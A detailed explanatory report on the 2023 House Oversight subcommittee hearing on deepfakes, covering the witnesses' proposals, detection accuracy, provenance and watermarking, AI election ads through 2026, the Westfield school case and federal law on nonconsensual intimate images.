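# The House Oversight Hearing "Advances in Deepfake Technology," November 2023

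## How the hearing came about and who testified

A subcommittee of the United States House Oversight Committee held the hearing "Advances in Deepfake Technology" on 8 November 2023. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired the hearing, where members questioned four witnesses for about an hour about images, video and sound faked with artificial intelligence. Most of the questions were about sexual images of women and children, though fakes from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the risk to elections also came up. Eighteen months later, Congress passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people, real or fake, without their consent. The timing alone does not show that the hearing helped bring about the law, which the subcommittee had no power to write itself.

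A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. Courthouse News defined the word similarly in its coverage of the hearing. Sam Gregory, one of the witnesses, used the broader term "deepfake technologies" in his written statement, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023). It covers any image, video or audio that AI has wholly or partly produced, including an AI-made fantasy landscape as well as a forged speech. A rule requiring labels on everything in Gregory's category would therefore affect far more people than a ban on forgeries.

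A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person that someone shares without that person's consent. It may be a genuine photograph, which is what people usually mean by "revenge porn", or a fake. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is sexual imagery of minors. The speakers at the hearing also used that term for AI-generated images, although they were unsure how far the legal definition covered them. A fake nude of a fifteen-year-old may belong to both categories.

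### What an oversight subcommittee can do

Mace's panel, the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, could call witnesses, put them under oath, question them and publish what they said. Under House rules the Oversight Committee may investigate almost any subject, but the laws it drafts mostly concern how the federal government runs itself. One example is FITARA, a law on federal purchases of information technology. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, plainly regarded that law as the committee's proper work, and he opened by complaining that the panel had held no hearing on how well agencies were carrying it out.

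The House Judiciary Committee handles criminal law, so a bill to punish the makers of sexual deepfakes would go there. The Energy and Commerce Committee handles consumer protection, including the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so a bill to have the commission enforce duties on websites would go to that committee. Mace's subcommittee would handle neither bill, but its members could still introduce such bills and use the testimony to argue for them.

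### From October to November

The committee first set the hearing for 10 a.m. on Tuesday, 24 October. The notice for that date, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), lists three witnesses: Gregory, the computer scientist David Doermann, and Dana Rao, general counsel and chief trust officer of the software company Adobe. The House had removed its speaker three weeks earlier and had not yet agreed on a new one. According to Axios' *Speaker fight derails work to combat deepfakes* (2023), Connolly's spokesman, Nick Burroughs, said most of the committee's hearings, including this one, were postponed because of "the speaker situation."

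The delay gave the witnesses two new topics. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, with a section on labelling and authenticating content. In early November, newspapers reported that boys at a New Jersey high school had shared AI-made nude images of their classmates, and Mace, Connolly and Doermann all raised the case in their opening statements. Sexual images were already on the agenda before those reports. In an interview for Fox News' *Nancy Mace sounds alarm on AI deepfakes*, Mace had named AI-generated pornography and child abuse imagery among her reasons for the October hearing.

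Mace announced the new date on 2 November. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Hearing on Deepfakes* (2023) listed Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic in place of Rao, without explaining the change. Adobe and Truepic both back the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to media files, so the same industry was still represented. In an updated notice under the old title, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), the committee moved the start from 2 p.m. to 3:15 p.m. and added a fourth witness, the law professor Spencer Overton, chosen by the Democratic minority.

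According to the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), the session ran from 3:41 to 4:43 p.m. Six of the subcommittee's fourteen members were present: the Republicans Mace, William Timmons, Tim Burchett, Nick Langworthy and Eric Burlison, and Connolly as the only Democrat. Langworthy introduced Doermann, whose university is in his part of New York, and asked no questions. The other five had five minutes each for questions, which left little room for detail. Mace had a minute left when she asked whether the law needed to change, and she offered each witness about 20 seconds to answer.

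### The four witnesses

Ibrahim was an executive vice president of Truepic, which sells provenance software, which attaches a signed record of origin to a picture or video. He had been an American diplomat from 2009 to 2017, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mounir Ibrahim*. In his written statement, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), he described watching Syrian protesters risk their lives in 2011 to film the violence against them, and later, at the United Nations, hearing governments dismiss such footage as fake before deepfakes existed. He also had a commercial interest. Truepic was a founding member of C2PA, as he acknowledged in his author's note to *Digital Authenticity Can Power Economic Growth* (2025). He urged federal agencies to sign their own communications and to use authenticated photographs to monitor aid projects, and Truepic sells tools for such work. He was open about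 this interest, and several of his nine pages describe the company's products. He also advised the committee to look at the alternatives, watermarking and detection. He promised that authenticated images would "dramatically" lower the government's costs, but he based this on Truepic's own experience and gave no figures.

Doermann was interim chair of computer science and engineering at the University at Buffalo. Before that he had managed research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, including MediFor (Media Forensics), which he started to detect manipulated images at scale. Langworthy said Doermann oversaw $150 million in funding there. Doermann had also testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. Good Morning America reported that members at that hearing discussed automatic detection, penalties for creators and rules for social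 media companies, and worried about the First Amendment. Members discussed much the same things in 2023. Doermann asked for research money for his own field, but he also told the subcommittee that detecting and removing fakes could no longer solve the problem. Someone merely promoting detection research would be unlikely to say that, which makes him a fairly credible witness on the point.

Gregory ran WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people film abuses and get their footage believed. It had worked on deepfakes since 2018 under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic", and journalists and activists asked it to help analyse suspicious recordings. WITNESS also belonged to C2PA, and Gregory told the committee that it had co-chaired the coalition's taskforce on threats and harms. Two of the four witnesses therefore came from C2PA members. WITNESS had joined largely to press for privacy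 and human rights protections in the coalition's standard. Part of Gregory's statement came from testimony for a Senate hearing that September.

Overton taught law at George Washington University and studied civil rights, democracy and disinformation. He had no product to sell or standard to defend. His written statement, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), argued over some ten pages that deepfakes harm women, people of color and religious minorities most. Its only advice to Congress, in one sentence at the end, was to act together across parties. He gave more specific advice only when answering questions at the hearing.

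### What they asked Congress to do

| Witness | In writing | Aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim | Teach the public about provenance records; create incentives for platforms to adopt them; use them in government | Much the same, and get AI models to mark their output so that police can trace sexual images |
| Doermann (2023), in *Statement for the Record* | Media literacy in schools; stronger privacy and consent laws; platform policies against deepfakes; research money | The same, and have platforms share what they learn; fund work on AI that can explain its decisions |
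| Gregory | Federal law on sexual deepfakes; provenance that protects privacy; money for detection; duties for AI developers and platforms; a general data privacy law | The same without the data privacy law, and make sexual deepfakes harder to find through search engines |
| Overton | Bipartisan action, not specified | Pass the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, with criminal and civil penalties for both creators and distributors; legislate on CSAM |

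Overton endorsed a bill from Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, that Connolly had already co-sponsored. Overton advised against writing an intent requirement so strict that victims could rarely prove a violation.

All four witnesses said yes when Burchett asked whether AI-generated sexual images of children, "real or not", should be illegal. All four also wanted action on sexual deepfakes of adults, but they differed in how much they emphasized legislation. Gregory wanted federal law on intimate images to cover synthetic ones, and Overton agreed. Doermann asked for "comprehensive laws". Ibrahim encouraged an "examination of laws", then immediately returned to having AI systems mark their output.

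The panel's main disagreement, which the witnesses did not argue out, was over whether marking images would help against sexual deepfakes. Gregory said that telling real from fake is often beside the point with these images, because the harm does not depend on anyone being fooled, so they need responses other than provenance or detection. Ibrahim wanted marks to help police trace an image and get it taken down. Gregory's objection does not quite apply to that use, but Doermann raised one that does. When Timmons proposed compulsory disclosure, Doermann replied that people willing to make these images will not follow a labelling rule either. Ibrahim's best answer, given to Burchett, was that if enough models adopt safeguards, bad actors have to fall back on tools that are harder to use.

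Doermann and Gregory also disagreed about what to expect of the public. Doermann put awareness and digital literacy "first and foremost". In writing, he hoped that such programmes would help people recognise deepfakes; when he spoke, he hoped only that people would learn that deepfakes exist and stop passing them on. Gregory thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to recognise them, since telltale errors such as six-fingered hands disappear as the tools improve.

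### The spoken and the written record

Other remarks also differed between the written and spoken testimony. Ibrahim wrote that he doubted Congress could "just legislate our way out of this problem", though he allowed that specific laws could help. At the hearing, he left out the doubt and said that legislation "can be powerful". Doermann wrote that, when it comes to the harm, "this is a race we will likely never win". He left that line out of his spoken remarks and ended them by saying he had no doubt that people working together could solve the problems they had created.

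The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023) mixes written and spoken testimony without marking the difference. The quotations under "Key Takeaways" come from the written statements, and those under "Member Highlights" come from the exchanges in the room. Ibrahim wrote, passing on other people's estimates, that 90 percent of new online content might be wholly or partly synthetic within a year or two, but a reader would assume he said this to the members. The wrap-up quotes the three witnesses from the committee's original November list and leaves out Overton. Connolly also sent Ibrahim written questions after the hearing. The transcript's index lists them, but the printed volume contains neither the questions nor any answers.

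No victim, prosecutor or platform representative testified. The closest thing to a victim's account was a passage Overton read from an essay by Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found herself in deepfake pornography. Doermann said that websites have little reason to remove fakes while clicks sell advertising, and no one was there to respond for the websites. The lack of a prosecutor was most apparent when Burchett asked how investigators can establish the age of a person in an AI-generated image. Ibrahim talked about watermarks, Doermann about educating the legal system and Gregory about tools for sorting large volumes of material, while Overton said the evidence problems were very challenging, but none of them answered the question. Mace filled some of these gaps with a second hearing in March 2024. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Second Hearing on Deepfakes*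 (2024) lists a parent from the New Jersey school and the general counsel of the technology trade group NetChoice among the witnesses.

Press coverage was modest, and outlets emphasized different issues. Miller's *Transcript* (2023), published in Tech Policy Press the day after the hearing, summarized each witness's testimony, provided a lightly edited text of the session, and found a consensus on public awareness and legislation. FedScoop's *AI deepfake detection requires NSF and DARPA funding and new legislation* led with Connolly's call for research money and noted that both parties wanted the government to regulate. FedScoop and Courthouse News both repeated his figure that 96 percent of deepfake videos are nonconsensual pornography. FedScoop named the source as the Dutch company Sensity, whose count dated from 2019. The Washington Times (2023) opened with deception, fraud and national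 security, and quoted Mace on the false videos circulating from Israel, Gaza and Ukraine.

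## Election and wartime deepfakes, and the tools proposed to identify them

In their opening statements, Mace and Connolly both mentioned a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. It surfaced in March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's invasion. Connolly said it had circulated very widely and that Ukraine had quickly debunked it. Zelensky replied the same day with a genuine video. Connolly thought a fake of this kind could start or end a war, but neither he nor Mace mentioned any soldier who had obeyed this one, probably in large part because Zelensky answered it so quickly.

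The evidence on Gaza was weaker. Connolly showed one AI-generated image and said that such fakes had made it much harder to tell truth from fiction. Mace mentioned videos from Israel, Gaza and Ukraine that had turned out to be inauthentic, a wider category than deepfakes because it includes old footage with a false caption. Neither said who made the fakes, how many people believed them or what anyone did as a result.

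Only one of the witnesses' examples involved a fake that might have changed an American election. In February 2023, on the eve of Chicago's mayoral election, an account called Chicago Lakefront News posted a clip in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to say that in his day a police officer could kill 17 or 18 civilians and nobody would have minded. Overton (2023), in *Testimony of Spencer Overton*, called the clip a "likely" deepfake and wrote that thousands of people had shared it, but the Brennan Center article he cited mentioned thousands of views, not shares. At the hearing he dropped the "likely", said the clip had gone viral and added that the candidate lost. Vallas came first in the February vote and lost the runoff to Brandon Johnson in April. The clip may have cost him some votes, but Overton offered no evidence that it did, and it is a weak explanation for his defeat because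 he came first in the vote held just after it appeared.

Overton also predicted that AI video would let troll farms put realistic faces and voices on fake social media pages, where they had relied on still photos and imitated slang. He based this on the 2016 presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, ran Facebook pages under invented Black American identities. One page, Williams & Kalvin, supposedly belonged to two Black men from Atlanta, and on Election Day it carried a paid advertisement urging Black users to boycott the vote. By Overton's figures, the agency spent only about $20,257 on 1,087 advertisements for two Black audience groups, and users saw them 15.8 million times and clicked on them 1.6 million times. His prediction seems plausible, but about one view in ten led to a click without any deepfakes, so it is unclear how much more deepfakes would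 have added. Clicks also do not show how many people stayed home instead of voting.

### The liar's dividend

Several speakers also worried that deepfakes undermine trust in genuine recordings. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone incriminated by a real recording can claim it is fake, without using any AI, and leave enough people unsure for the denial to work. In a passage that Overton quoted, they add that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, which is a difficulty for Doermann's view that public awareness should come first.

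Mace's "classic case" was Hunter Biden's laptop, which many people had wrongly attributed to Russian disinformation. It fits the term only loosely, because people mostly argued about where the files had come from, not whether AI had made them. Overton gave a closer example. Bystanders' videos of police killings have led to convictions, as in the case of George Floyd, and he feared that people would call the next such video a deepfake. He quoted the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who argues that the burden of proof may then shift to whoever filmed it.

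Gregory (2023) gave some first-hand evidence that people already use the tactic. In *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS*, he wrote that false claims of fakery were the most common kind of incident in his organisation's work on suspected deepfakes. People send WITNESS recordings that are already in dispute, so its cases do not show how common the tactic is overall. Gregory also thought free online detection tools had made matters worse, because members of the public ran real footage through them and then doubted it more.

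### How reliable detection is

Detection means examining a finished file to judge whether AI made or altered it. Developers train a detector on files they have labelled real or fake. The detector then checks a new file for traces it has learned to associate with fakes, such as a faint boundary where a swapped face meets the original head, and gives the file a score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

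When Burlison asked whether AI could identify a deepfake video, Doermann answered "Not reliably enough" and put the accuracy at "85 percent maybe", without specifying a test or type of media. Gregory had similarly written that even several techniques together were unlikely to exceed 85 to 90 percent. Doermann added that whenever researchers release a detector, adversaries can use AI to hide the traces it detects. He said even 99.9 percent accuracy would not be enough for the large platforms, because they handle so much material that the false alarms would be almost prohibitive.

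As an example with invented numbers, suppose that people upload 100 million files, of which 100,000 are fake, and that the detector is equally accurate on real and fake files.

| Accuracy | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine files flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99,900 | 100 | 99,900 | 50% |
| 85% | 85,000 | 15,000 | 14,985,000 | about 99.4% |

Genuine files outnumber fakes by 999 to one here, so even a tiny error rate on genuine files produces as many mistaken flags as correct ones. Timmons suggested making some websites find and delete pornographic deepfakes automatically. If a site used the 85 percent detector and deleted everything it flagged, it would delete almost 15 million genuine files along with 85,000 fakes.

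A much smaller share of a detector's flags are false alarms when someone already has a reason to suspect the files. If a newsroom receives 1,000 disputed clips and half are fake, the same 85 percent detector flags 500 clips, 75 of them genuine. Gregory wanted detection tools for journalists, human rights defenders and election officials, who mostly work with such disputed material, so Doermann's point about false alarms hardly affects his request.

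Overton told the subcommittee that deepfake detectors make more mistakes on videos of people of color. His main source was Trinh and Liu's *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021), which tested three detectors, two of them in two versions, on faces balanced by race and gender. It found that error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups. Overton quoted this figure, but it illustrates his point poorly because it comes from a detector that had its highest error rate on white women (31.3 percent) and its lowest on African women (20.6 percent).

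Other results in the same study support him better. The two most accurate detectors both did worst on African men, with error rates of 13.0 and 13.6 percent, compared with 7.6 and 9.5 percent for the groups they did best on. The more accurate of the two wrongly flagged 22.4 percent of real pictures of Asian women as fake, but 6.8 percent of those of white men. Trinh and Liu suspected that the training material caused these differences, but could not confirm it. White people appeared in 61.7 percent of the real videos in a widely used collection, and many of the training fakes put an Asian woman's face on a white woman's head, so the software could have learned to treat Asian features as a sign of a fake. The study tested research detectors from 2021 or earlier, which may not behave like today's commercial products.

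Later tests suggest that "85 percent maybe" was, if anything, too high for the fakes people meet online. Most of these tests use AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file, so guessing would get 50 percent. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, in 52 languages. On this material, the AUC of the best freely available detectors was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older academic tests. Commercial products did better, but still worse than human forensic analysts. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), none reached 90 percent accuracy.

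Free tools may have more room to improve than those results suggest. The leading commercial product identified 82 percent of the images correctly, and in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81 percent with a simple open method just by tuning it better. But in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 deepfake images with current methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60 percent. Ordinary JPEG compression could make the results significantly worse.

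Advertised accuracy, even when honest, is therefore a poor guide to real-world performance. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that detectors score markedly lower in real-world tests than in vendors' marketing. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector with an AUC of around 99 percent on controlled test sets but 80 to 81 percent on WildDeepfake, a collection of fakes from the internet.

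### Provenance records and watermarks

Ibrahim wanted to start earlier, when someone makes the file. Under the C2PA standard, the camera, phone or AI generator records facts such as the time and the tool used. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and uses a secret key to sign the facts and the hash together. A certificate identifies the key's owner. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed entry for its changes. To read the record, a website or app checks the signature and computes the hash again. If the new hash matches the signed one, nobody has altered the picture since the last signature.

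The record is easy to lose. It is normally stored as extra data inside the file, so a screenshot does not capture it, and many platforms strip out such data when they process an upload. Gregory noted that a removed record can be reconnected with its picture, but this requires a surviving copy of the record and a way to find it. A missing record is therefore no sign that a picture is fake. A picture with an intact record can also be misleading. Gregory gave the example of a foreign state broadcaster that documents all its footage properly and still produces unreliable journalism.

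A hidden watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID, for example, changes the pixels in ways that people cannot see but a matching program can recognise. Gregory wrote that such marks increasingly survive cropping, filters and compression. But they usually carry much less information than a signed record, and one company's software may not recognise another's mark. Visible labels are weaker still because anyone can crop them out.

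Ibrahim argued that people make better decisions when they can see whether a file is authentic, edited or synthetic, and that this works only if devices and platforms share a standard. Provenance seems most useful against the liar's dividend. Someone who films an attack with a signing camera can point to the signature if a government calls the footage fake. Truepic had already worked with Microsoft in Ukraine to help partners of the American aid agency USAID document damaged heritage sites and infrastructure. Ibrahim also recommended signed government messages, but these would help against a fake like the Zelensky video only if viewers already expected the president's real messages to carry a signature.

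Doermann's objection that bad actors will not comply matters little for this use, since the honest party does the signing. It applies much more strongly to Timmons's proposal to treat videos without metadata as malicious and have AI find and delete them. Doermann agreed that this was possible in theory, but warned that people can forge metadata and even the "fingerprints" that identify a particular camera. Such a rule would also delete genuine footage from anyone whose phone does not support the standard.

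Watermarking is harder with open-source models. Ibrahim said most AI-generated child abuse material comes from these models and hoped their developers would add watermarks. But Gregory pointed out that a user can remove an invisible watermark by deleting the line of code that creates it. He cited an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. He saw promise in a method from Meta that builds the watermark into the model, which makes it harder to remove.

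Gregory supported provenance as long as it protected privacy. He thought a record should show how someone made a file, not who made it, because governments could use personal data for surveillance and some people, such as survivors of domestic violence, need to stay anonymous. He accepted that the law might require AI labels in a few specific cases, but he wanted records on ordinary photographs to be voluntary and open to redaction. C2PA does not require a name, but Ibrahim described Truepic's product as fixing the time, date and location in the file. A protester might not want those details recorded, even if a court might want them.

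More devices and AI tools have adopted the C2PA standard since the hearing. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches C2PA records to photographs from its camera app, and OpenAI attached them to videos from its Sora generator. Platforms have been slower to show the records to users. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was synthetic, in a notice inside the video's description.

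### Federal policy and the 2026 midterms

Ibrahim praised Section 4.5 of Biden's executive order at the hearing, nine days after the order was issued. The section required the Commerce Department to report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content and then to write guidance, which would lead to instructions for federal agencies on marking their own material. It did not require anything of political campaigns. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement for further work.

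The main election bills came from the Senate. In September 2023, senators including Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. It would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, which Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced in March 2024, would instead require a disclaimer on political ads made substantially with AI. Overton had said at the hearing that courts accept disclosure rules much more readily than restrictions, which favours the second approach. The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on either. Klobuchar reintroduced the first in 2025.

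In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a fake Biden voice telling them to stay away from the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, mentioned the robocall in a letter about the 2026 election and urged the private sector to act in the coming months. In March 2026 there was still no federal regulation of AI in political messaging, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

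States had moved faster, and more than 30 had some law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a label that viewers can see or hear, and Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata. Some states ban certain deepfakes outright.

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced campaign ads by early September 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that by 11 October the group had found 220 videos backed by more than $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a post-election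 total of $187 million and attributed 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. These figures include both deepfakes and ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake.

More than 70 percent of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed the patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure. Doermann's objection is weakest for paid political advertising. A campaign that buys ads is easy to identify and has a reputation and money to lose, so it is much more likely than an anonymous forger to obey a labelling rule.

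A label can still be easy to miss. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm put the words "AI-generated" in small type in the corner of an ad in which an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, recited his old social media posts. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. PolitiFact reported in June that Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. By then, AI ads from another group, Citizens for Sanity, had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times.

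No one knows whether any of these ads changed votes. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims in an ad may influence voters even when they recognise that the ad is AI-generated. If he is right, clearer labels would solve only part of the problem.

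## What the law covered when students and others were targeted

Labels would have done little for the girls at Westfield High School, the New Jersey school discussed at the hearing, because the students who reported the pictures already knew that AI had made them. One of the girls later sued the boy she held responsible, and *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes her account using court documents. She alleges that the boy asked to follow her private Instagram account in the summer of 2023, when she was 15. After she accepted, she alleges, he copied photographs of her and several other girls, used an AI app to turn them into sexually explicit images and shared those images in a Snapchat group.

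The school learned of the pictures on 20 October, less than three weeks before the hearing. The principal emailed parents about "widespread misinformation" and "a very serious incident", and wrote that the school believed the images were no longer circulating. CBS News printed the email in *New Jersey high school students accused of making AI-generated pornographic images* and reported that the district would not say how many students the incident had affected.

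Counts of the victims varied widely. *Officials* (Yané, 2023) reported seven identified victims, but Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old who was one of them, thought there might be more than 30. A day later, *Call for action at Westfield High School* (Johnson, 2023) reported "at least 30" as a fact. Connolly told the subcommittee there were a dozen. Seven is the best-supported minimum, though even that is uncertain, since Good Morning America reported that neither Francesca nor her mother had seen the images and that ABC News could not confirm they existed.

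Her mother, Dorota Mani, testified at Mace's second hearing, in March 2024, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024). She complained that the school had called the girls to the office by name over the intercom while quietly taking most of the boys aside. She said only one boy was punished, with a one-day suspension. The district declined to discuss discipline, but told Singer it had investigated immediately, consulted the police and offered the class group counselling.

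The police brought no charges. They told the girl's family in January 2024 that they could not use what the school had gathered, and that the boy and possible witnesses would not talk or hand over their devices. TAPinto reported in *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) that the mayor and police chief had already explained that courts would not admit interviews that school staff held without a parent or lawyer present. The police described a lack of evidence, while members at the hearing treated Westfield as a sign of a gap in the law.

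The girl sued in federal court on 2 February. *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation* (Moen, 2024) reports that a judge soon ordered the boy not to view or share the images or delete anything from his devices. The order protected her while the case went on but did not decide whether he had broken the law.

Issaquah High School, near Seattle, was also unsure what the law required. When a detective asked an assistant principal there why she had not reported similar images of 14- and 15-year-olds, she asked what she was supposed to report. The detective told her that schools must report possible child sexual abuse material, but the district's lawyers maintained that it had no duty to report fake images to the police. In Beverly Hills, administrators called the police, and the school board expelled five students within weeks. Ibrahim also mentioned a case in Spain.

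### Why proving an image fake does not undo the harm

Gregory's argument that "real versus fake is often beside the point" fits Westfield well. A faked speech by a politician does damage mostly because people believe it, and a prompt correction can prevent much of that damage. A sexual image, however, humiliates the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. The Westfield girls still had to attend school with boys who had passed the pictures around, and Francesca Mani saw a group of boys in the hallway laughing at girls who were upset.

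In his written statement, Overton gave the more extreme example of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. After she criticised the prime minister, people shared a fake sex video of her more than 40,000 times. Strangers posted her address and threatened her with rape and death, and she stopped writing for a time. A forensic report on the video would not have stopped the threats. The DEFIANCE Act, a later bill to let victims sue, likewise included a finding that labels do not reduce the harm.

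Proving that an image is fake can still help someone whose employer or family believes it, but it doesn't undo the rest of the harm. Even so, the law in 2023 often depended on whether an image was real.

### What the statistics counted

Connolly's figure of 96 percent came from Sensity, then called Deeptrace, which had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. The count predated the easy-to-use image generators that worried the witnesses. Mace said more than 90 percent of deepfake "images" were pornographic, but the studies behind such figures counted videos.

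Overton used newer numbers from *2023 State of Deepfakes* by Home Security Heroes, a consumer security website. The study found that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 percent of those depicted women. It also reported 21,019 pornographic deepfake videos for 2023, up 464 percent from 3,725 in 2022. Overton cited the study in early November, so the 2023 figure must be a partial count or a projection.

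The same study found that 94 percent of the people in these videos were actresses, singers or social media influencers, so it is much better evidence about celebrities than about students. The Westfield images would not have appeared in the study, because it counted only videos and outside researchers cannot see into a private Snapchat group. When Gregory cited a similar estimate, he noted that it covered public websites but not social media, private sharing or manipulated photos.

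Because of these gaps, the totals are probably too low, perhaps by a lot. The percentages could be too high if the researchers found most of their videos on pornographic sites, where other kinds of deepfake would not appear. It seems safe to conclude that sexual deepfakes mostly target women and were increasing quickly, but not that exactly 96 or 98 percent of all deepfakes were pornographic.

### Adults and the federal right to sue

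In November 2023, no federal criminal law specifically covered sharing nonconsensual intimate images of adults, real or fake. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) noted that prosecutors could sometimes use laws on threats, extortion, harassment or obscenity. Congress later made such sharing a specific crime in the Take It Down Act.

Adults did have a federal right to sue, which took effect in October 2022. *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets a person sue someone who discloses an intimate image of them knowing that they did not consent, or recklessly ignoring whether they did. A successful plaintiff can recover either actual damages or $150,000, plus legal costs, and the court can order the defendant to stop. Consent to making a picture, or to sending it to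 one person, is not consent to sharing it further. The section has exceptions for commercial pornography, good-faith reports to the police and matters of public concern.

The section does not mention fakes. It covers images that show the uncovered private parts of "an identifiable individual", or that person in sexual conduct. In a face swap, the face is the victim's but the body usually belongs to a pornographic performer. Because the section defines a "depicted individual" as someone whose body appears "in whole or in part", a victim could argue that her face is part of her body. A defendant would reply that the private parts shown are not hers. Someone whose own clothed photograph had been altered might have a slightly better argument, because more of the picture is of her.

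Timmons argued for the broad reading. He said the section existed to deal with this kind of harm, and that if nobody can distinguish a fake from a real image, "there is no difference." Mace had read the section that day and thought it covered only real images. When Timmons asked Overton whether a victim could use the section to sue over a deepfake, Overton said there was an argument, but the question was whether it would "hold water."

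The Westfield lawsuit might not settle whether section 6851 covers fakes of adults. The girl asked for $150,000 for each time someone shared the images, which matches the amount in section 6851. But victims of child sexual exploitation crimes can seek the same sum under federal law, and she also called the images child pornography in her complaint. She could therefore win without a court ruling on whether section 6851 covers fakes.

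Suing a website was even harder, because section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects websites from civil claims over material their users post. The Congressional Research Service thought courts would probably apply that protection to section 6851 claims too.

Nearly every state had a law against revenge porn, but Overton told Connolly that these laws did not clearly cover deepfakes and that only some states had passed separate laws that did. Many state laws also require proof that the defendant meant to harm the victim. *Is Deepfake Pornography Illegal?*, a legal guide, notes that people often make these images only for their own gratification. A boy who said he had shared a picture as a joke might also escape such a law, which helps explain why Overton warned Congress against strict intent requirements.

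### Satire and the First Amendment

Connolly doubted that Congress could simply ban these images. He imagined a caricaturist using AI to draw a politician as the emperor with no clothes, wearing only a crown, to suggest that the politician lacked merit. Connolly did not consider that pornography, but he asked whether putting the same politician in a plainly pornographic fake would cross a legal line.

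"I think the answer is yes," Overton said, though he added that lawmakers must be very careful with satire and parody. He also thought that sexual fakes of women in politics were a problem even when their makers called them satire. Connolly pointed out that public officials have limited redress for libel, which Overton attributed to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court decision that makes it hard for them to win such cases. Overton's "yes" probably meant that Congress could ban the pornographic version. It cannot have meant that existing law clearly did, because he said minutes later that victims often had no recourse.

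He had some support from the courts. By 2022 the highest courts of five states had rejected free-speech challenges to laws on real intimate images. Four of them applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test, which few speech restrictions survive. They accepted that states have a compelling interest in protecting privacy and in preventing psychological and reputational harm.

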